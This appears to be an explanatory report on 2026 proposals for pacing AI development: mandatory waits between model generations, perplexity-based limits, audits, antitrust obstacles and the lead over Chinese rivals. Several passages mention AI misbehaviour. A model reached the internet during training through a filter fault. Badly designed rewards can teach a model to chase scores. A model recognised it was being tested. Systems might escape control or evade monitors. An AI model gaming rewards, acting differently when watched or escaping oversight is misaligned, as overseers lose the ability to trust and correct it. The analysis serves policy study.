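The idea of pacing AI development gained wide support only in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow it, but did not ask for a slowdown now. IFP examined the letter's three claims and found empirical support for the first, that companies are close to automating AI research. It found it plausible that this would be dangerous and that pacing is a good answer,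 but considered these two claims much harder to measure.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google backed the call the same day, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). Eight days later, a fault in OpenAI's network filters let an internal model reach the internet during training. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models and resumed training after 11 days.

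Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, was more specific. Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. When a model advanced the frontier, the company would also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

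A compulsory wait acts directly on generation time. In the earlier example, each round multiplied capability by 1.5 and could take as little as 30 days. Adding a wait to every such round changes a year's growth as follows:

| Wait after each round | Time per round | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 139-fold |
| 14 days | 44 days | 29-fold |
| 60 days | 90 days | 5-fold |
| 90 days | 120 days | 3.4-fold |

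The wait would also set a minimum length for each round, which by Ord's theorem rules out infinite growth by any finite date. It would give evaluators time to examine each model before developers used it to help build another.

But the rule would have to define a round. Under RLVR, every training step is a round. If the wait begins only when a model is finished, a company can put thousands of steps into one run and wait once at the end. Researchers could also keep working with the previous model during the wait, so development would slow less than the table shows.

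Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic keeps to its own rule. Work on alignment and security is exempt, and the company decides which work qualifies. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pre-training either. Anthropic did mention a delay of more than a month in its October securities filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. A compulsory wait would still need someone inside the companies to enforce it, so embedded auditors are part of this proposal too.

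### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI would limit how capable models become rather than how quickly each model helps to build the next. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

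To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model text it did not train on and records the probability p it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

perplexity = e^loss

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three correct tokens, its average loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions.

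OpenAI measures its models on its own internal code and publishes the loss, which it calls log-perplexity:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |
| Where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Small differences in loss may matter. Pachocki reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began to appear once OpenAI moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Nobody had known beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. In his September essay, *An Alien Mind*, he used the title phrase to describe what pre-training produces, an AI whose abilities are hard to predict. A limit on perplexity could catch such a model before anyone knew what to test it for and before reinforcement learning had brought out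 its abilities. Pachocki thinks AI could lead to a rapid series of discoveries about pre-training as early as 2027, too fast for monitoring research to keep up.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, broadened the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and proof of adequate safeguards before a developer passes each limit. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if people could no longer understand it. They set no number or date, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

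Pachocki names several weaknesses himself. Companies test on different text, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, since some text is unpredictable. Near that minimum, a small drop in loss could mean a large gain in intelligence. Perplexity also doesn't measure what models gain from reasoning at length.

### What Kaplan's reply means for the training loop

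That last weakness is central to Kaplan's reply. Pre-training loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning, and those can be very large, as his comparison of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's capability index shows:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz concludes from the same data that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pre-training. This pattern has since changed, because OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen steeply in 2026.

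Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. A developer could change how it ends pre-training, or train partly for something other than predicting the next token. The loss would look worse, but the finished product might be just as good. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, however capable it is. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might disagree about whether a subtler change was a trick. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so a bad score costs a company almost nothing, but the company would have to sell a worse model or lie to lower its score on a broad capability test.

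Third, developers who could not improve pre-training would turn to reinforcement learning, perhaps taking a smaller base model and training it much harder on tasks with rewards. Anthropic uses thousands of such tasks, and if the reward for one is badly designed, heavy training can teach the model to pursue high scores. Kaplan supports this with an automated audit of four recent Claude models, in which the larger ones misbehaved less. Scores ranged from 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the best, to 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the worst. This evidence is weak, as he partly concedes, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

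A limit on perplexity alone could at first speed up a loop built on reinforcement learning. Such a loop runs after pre-training, so the limit would not apply to it. A company that reached the limit could use the chips set aside for its next pre-training run to sample more attempts and run more rounds. Each round would also give the model another chance to learn tricks that its verifiers accept.

The limit might slow the loop later. Reinforcement learning on a given base model eventually reaches a plateau, and one way past it is to pre-train a better base model, which the limit would forbid. It is unknown whether the limit would slow the loop soon enough. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build smarter ones without breaching the limit.

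They still support the proposal as a first standard that developers could extend. Their other main concern is progress that companies discover but are not allowed to use during a limit. If a company found improvements worth 10% a month during a six-month limit, it could apply them all at once when the limit ended, and its next model would be 1.77 times as capable. They would therefore also limit research on better pre-training methods.

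Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and combine it with capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, embedded evaluators and a waiting period before internal use. This combination covers the loop much better than perplexity alone, but it is harder to write into an agreement because someone must decide what happens when the measures disagree. It also leaves OpenAI's worry about pre-training unresolved, since more capable base models can do more reasoning that never appears in their written text. Kaplan accepts this, but expects the models that monitor them to improve too.

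### Whether the leaders would gain

When leading companies ask for limits on their own industry, critics suspect them of protecting their position. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to shape regulation in its favour. Infobae observes that, by the companies' own account, they lose business by slowing down only if their competitors do not slow down too. A slower race might be a relief to OpenAI, since Infobae reports that four of OpenAI's computing contracts commit the company to about $710 billion over several years, 14 times its current annual revenue.

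The danger can be real even when companies share an interest in slowing down, and both companies say that their recent pauses put them at a disadvantage. Who gains also depends on the rule. A cap on the most capable models restricts only the companies that reach it, which lets the others catch up. Compulsory tests and audits are more likely to protect the leaders, because the cost takes up a larger share of a small company's income. To avoid this, the requirements would have to apply only above a threshold high enough to exempt companies far from the frontier.

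Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. Six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to hold back improvements to their products. American law forbids many agreements between competitors not to compete, and it has no general exception for safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a ban on competitive bidding that engineers had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

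Each company can still slow down on its own, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones that laboratories could adopt individually. But a company that acts alone takes on all the disadvantages of slowing down. Congress could solve the problem by requiring every company to follow the same limit or by exempting safety agreements from competition law. Both options require legislation, which is slow, so companies may have to wait for Congress before they can agree on limits, even though such an agreement is meant to give lawmakers more time.

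### How much time before rivals catch up

If the leading companies agree to slow down, companies outside the agreement can continue. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cyberattack skills at six to seven months.

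ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses a longer-run average lag of about seven months for Chinese models in general. The true American lead might be two months longer because of unreleased American models.

Chinese companies are so close to the leaders partly because they learn from them. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six of these companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. ChinaTalk describes one campaign, aimed at software engineering and long tasks, in which Alibaba exchanged 151 million messages with Anthropic's models. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters, and two people familiar with Chinese development called it one factor among several.

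IFP used differences in computing power to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese companies. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of around 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about half of that, or 6.5 months, so without it Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of seven. The estimate relies on few experiments, but it implies that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have fewer new models to learn from.

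How much time a slowdown could gain depends on the size of the lead. If the leaders are seven months ahead and stop completely, rivals who keep up their usual pace catch up in seven months. If the leaders instead continue at half speed, the gap shrinks by half a month each month, so catching up takes 14 months. In both cases, the leaders end up seven months behind where they would have been.

| Lead | Time to catch up if leaders stop | Time to catch up at half speed | Total delay |
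|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (best open-weight model) | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 7 months (Chinese average) | 7 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| 13.5 months (rivals who cannot copy) | 13.5 months | 27 months | 13.5 months |

The true figure for Chinese companies probably lies between the last two rows. They could keep learning from models already released, but this would help less as they approached the leaders' level.

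With a seven-month lead, a complete stop in development would end too early for a law that took 12 months, as SB 53 did. A slowdown to half speed would last just long enough, and over those 12 months it would cut the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete from about tenfold to about threefold.

These proposals assume that every leading company slows down and that the followers do not speed up. OpenAI and Anthropic are close enough to each other that either would gain very little time by slowing alone. A company that trains a model on its own improved answers does not need to copy a leader, so a rival that had this method working could continue past the point where the leaders stopped. A shortage of chips would be its main constraint, which is why IFP wants stricter export controls alongside preparations for pacing.

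ChinaTalk also considers delaying releases. If American companies kept each new model internal for another six months, their rivals would have to wait six months longer to copy it, and the American lead might hardly change. But this would not slow development inside the companies. The public would also have to wait longer to see new models, so governments would depend even more on reports and auditors.

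A verified agreement with China would make the size of the American lead less important. IFP recommends that the two governments draw up joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability, and that the United States build a data centre where outsiders can verify what the chips are doing. Such verification is still at an early stage. Amodei expects that, without an agreement, the American lead will limit how far democracies can slow down, and he wants to make that lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. If no lead is ever considered large enough, American companies will have a reason to keep automating AI research, which pacing is meant to slow.
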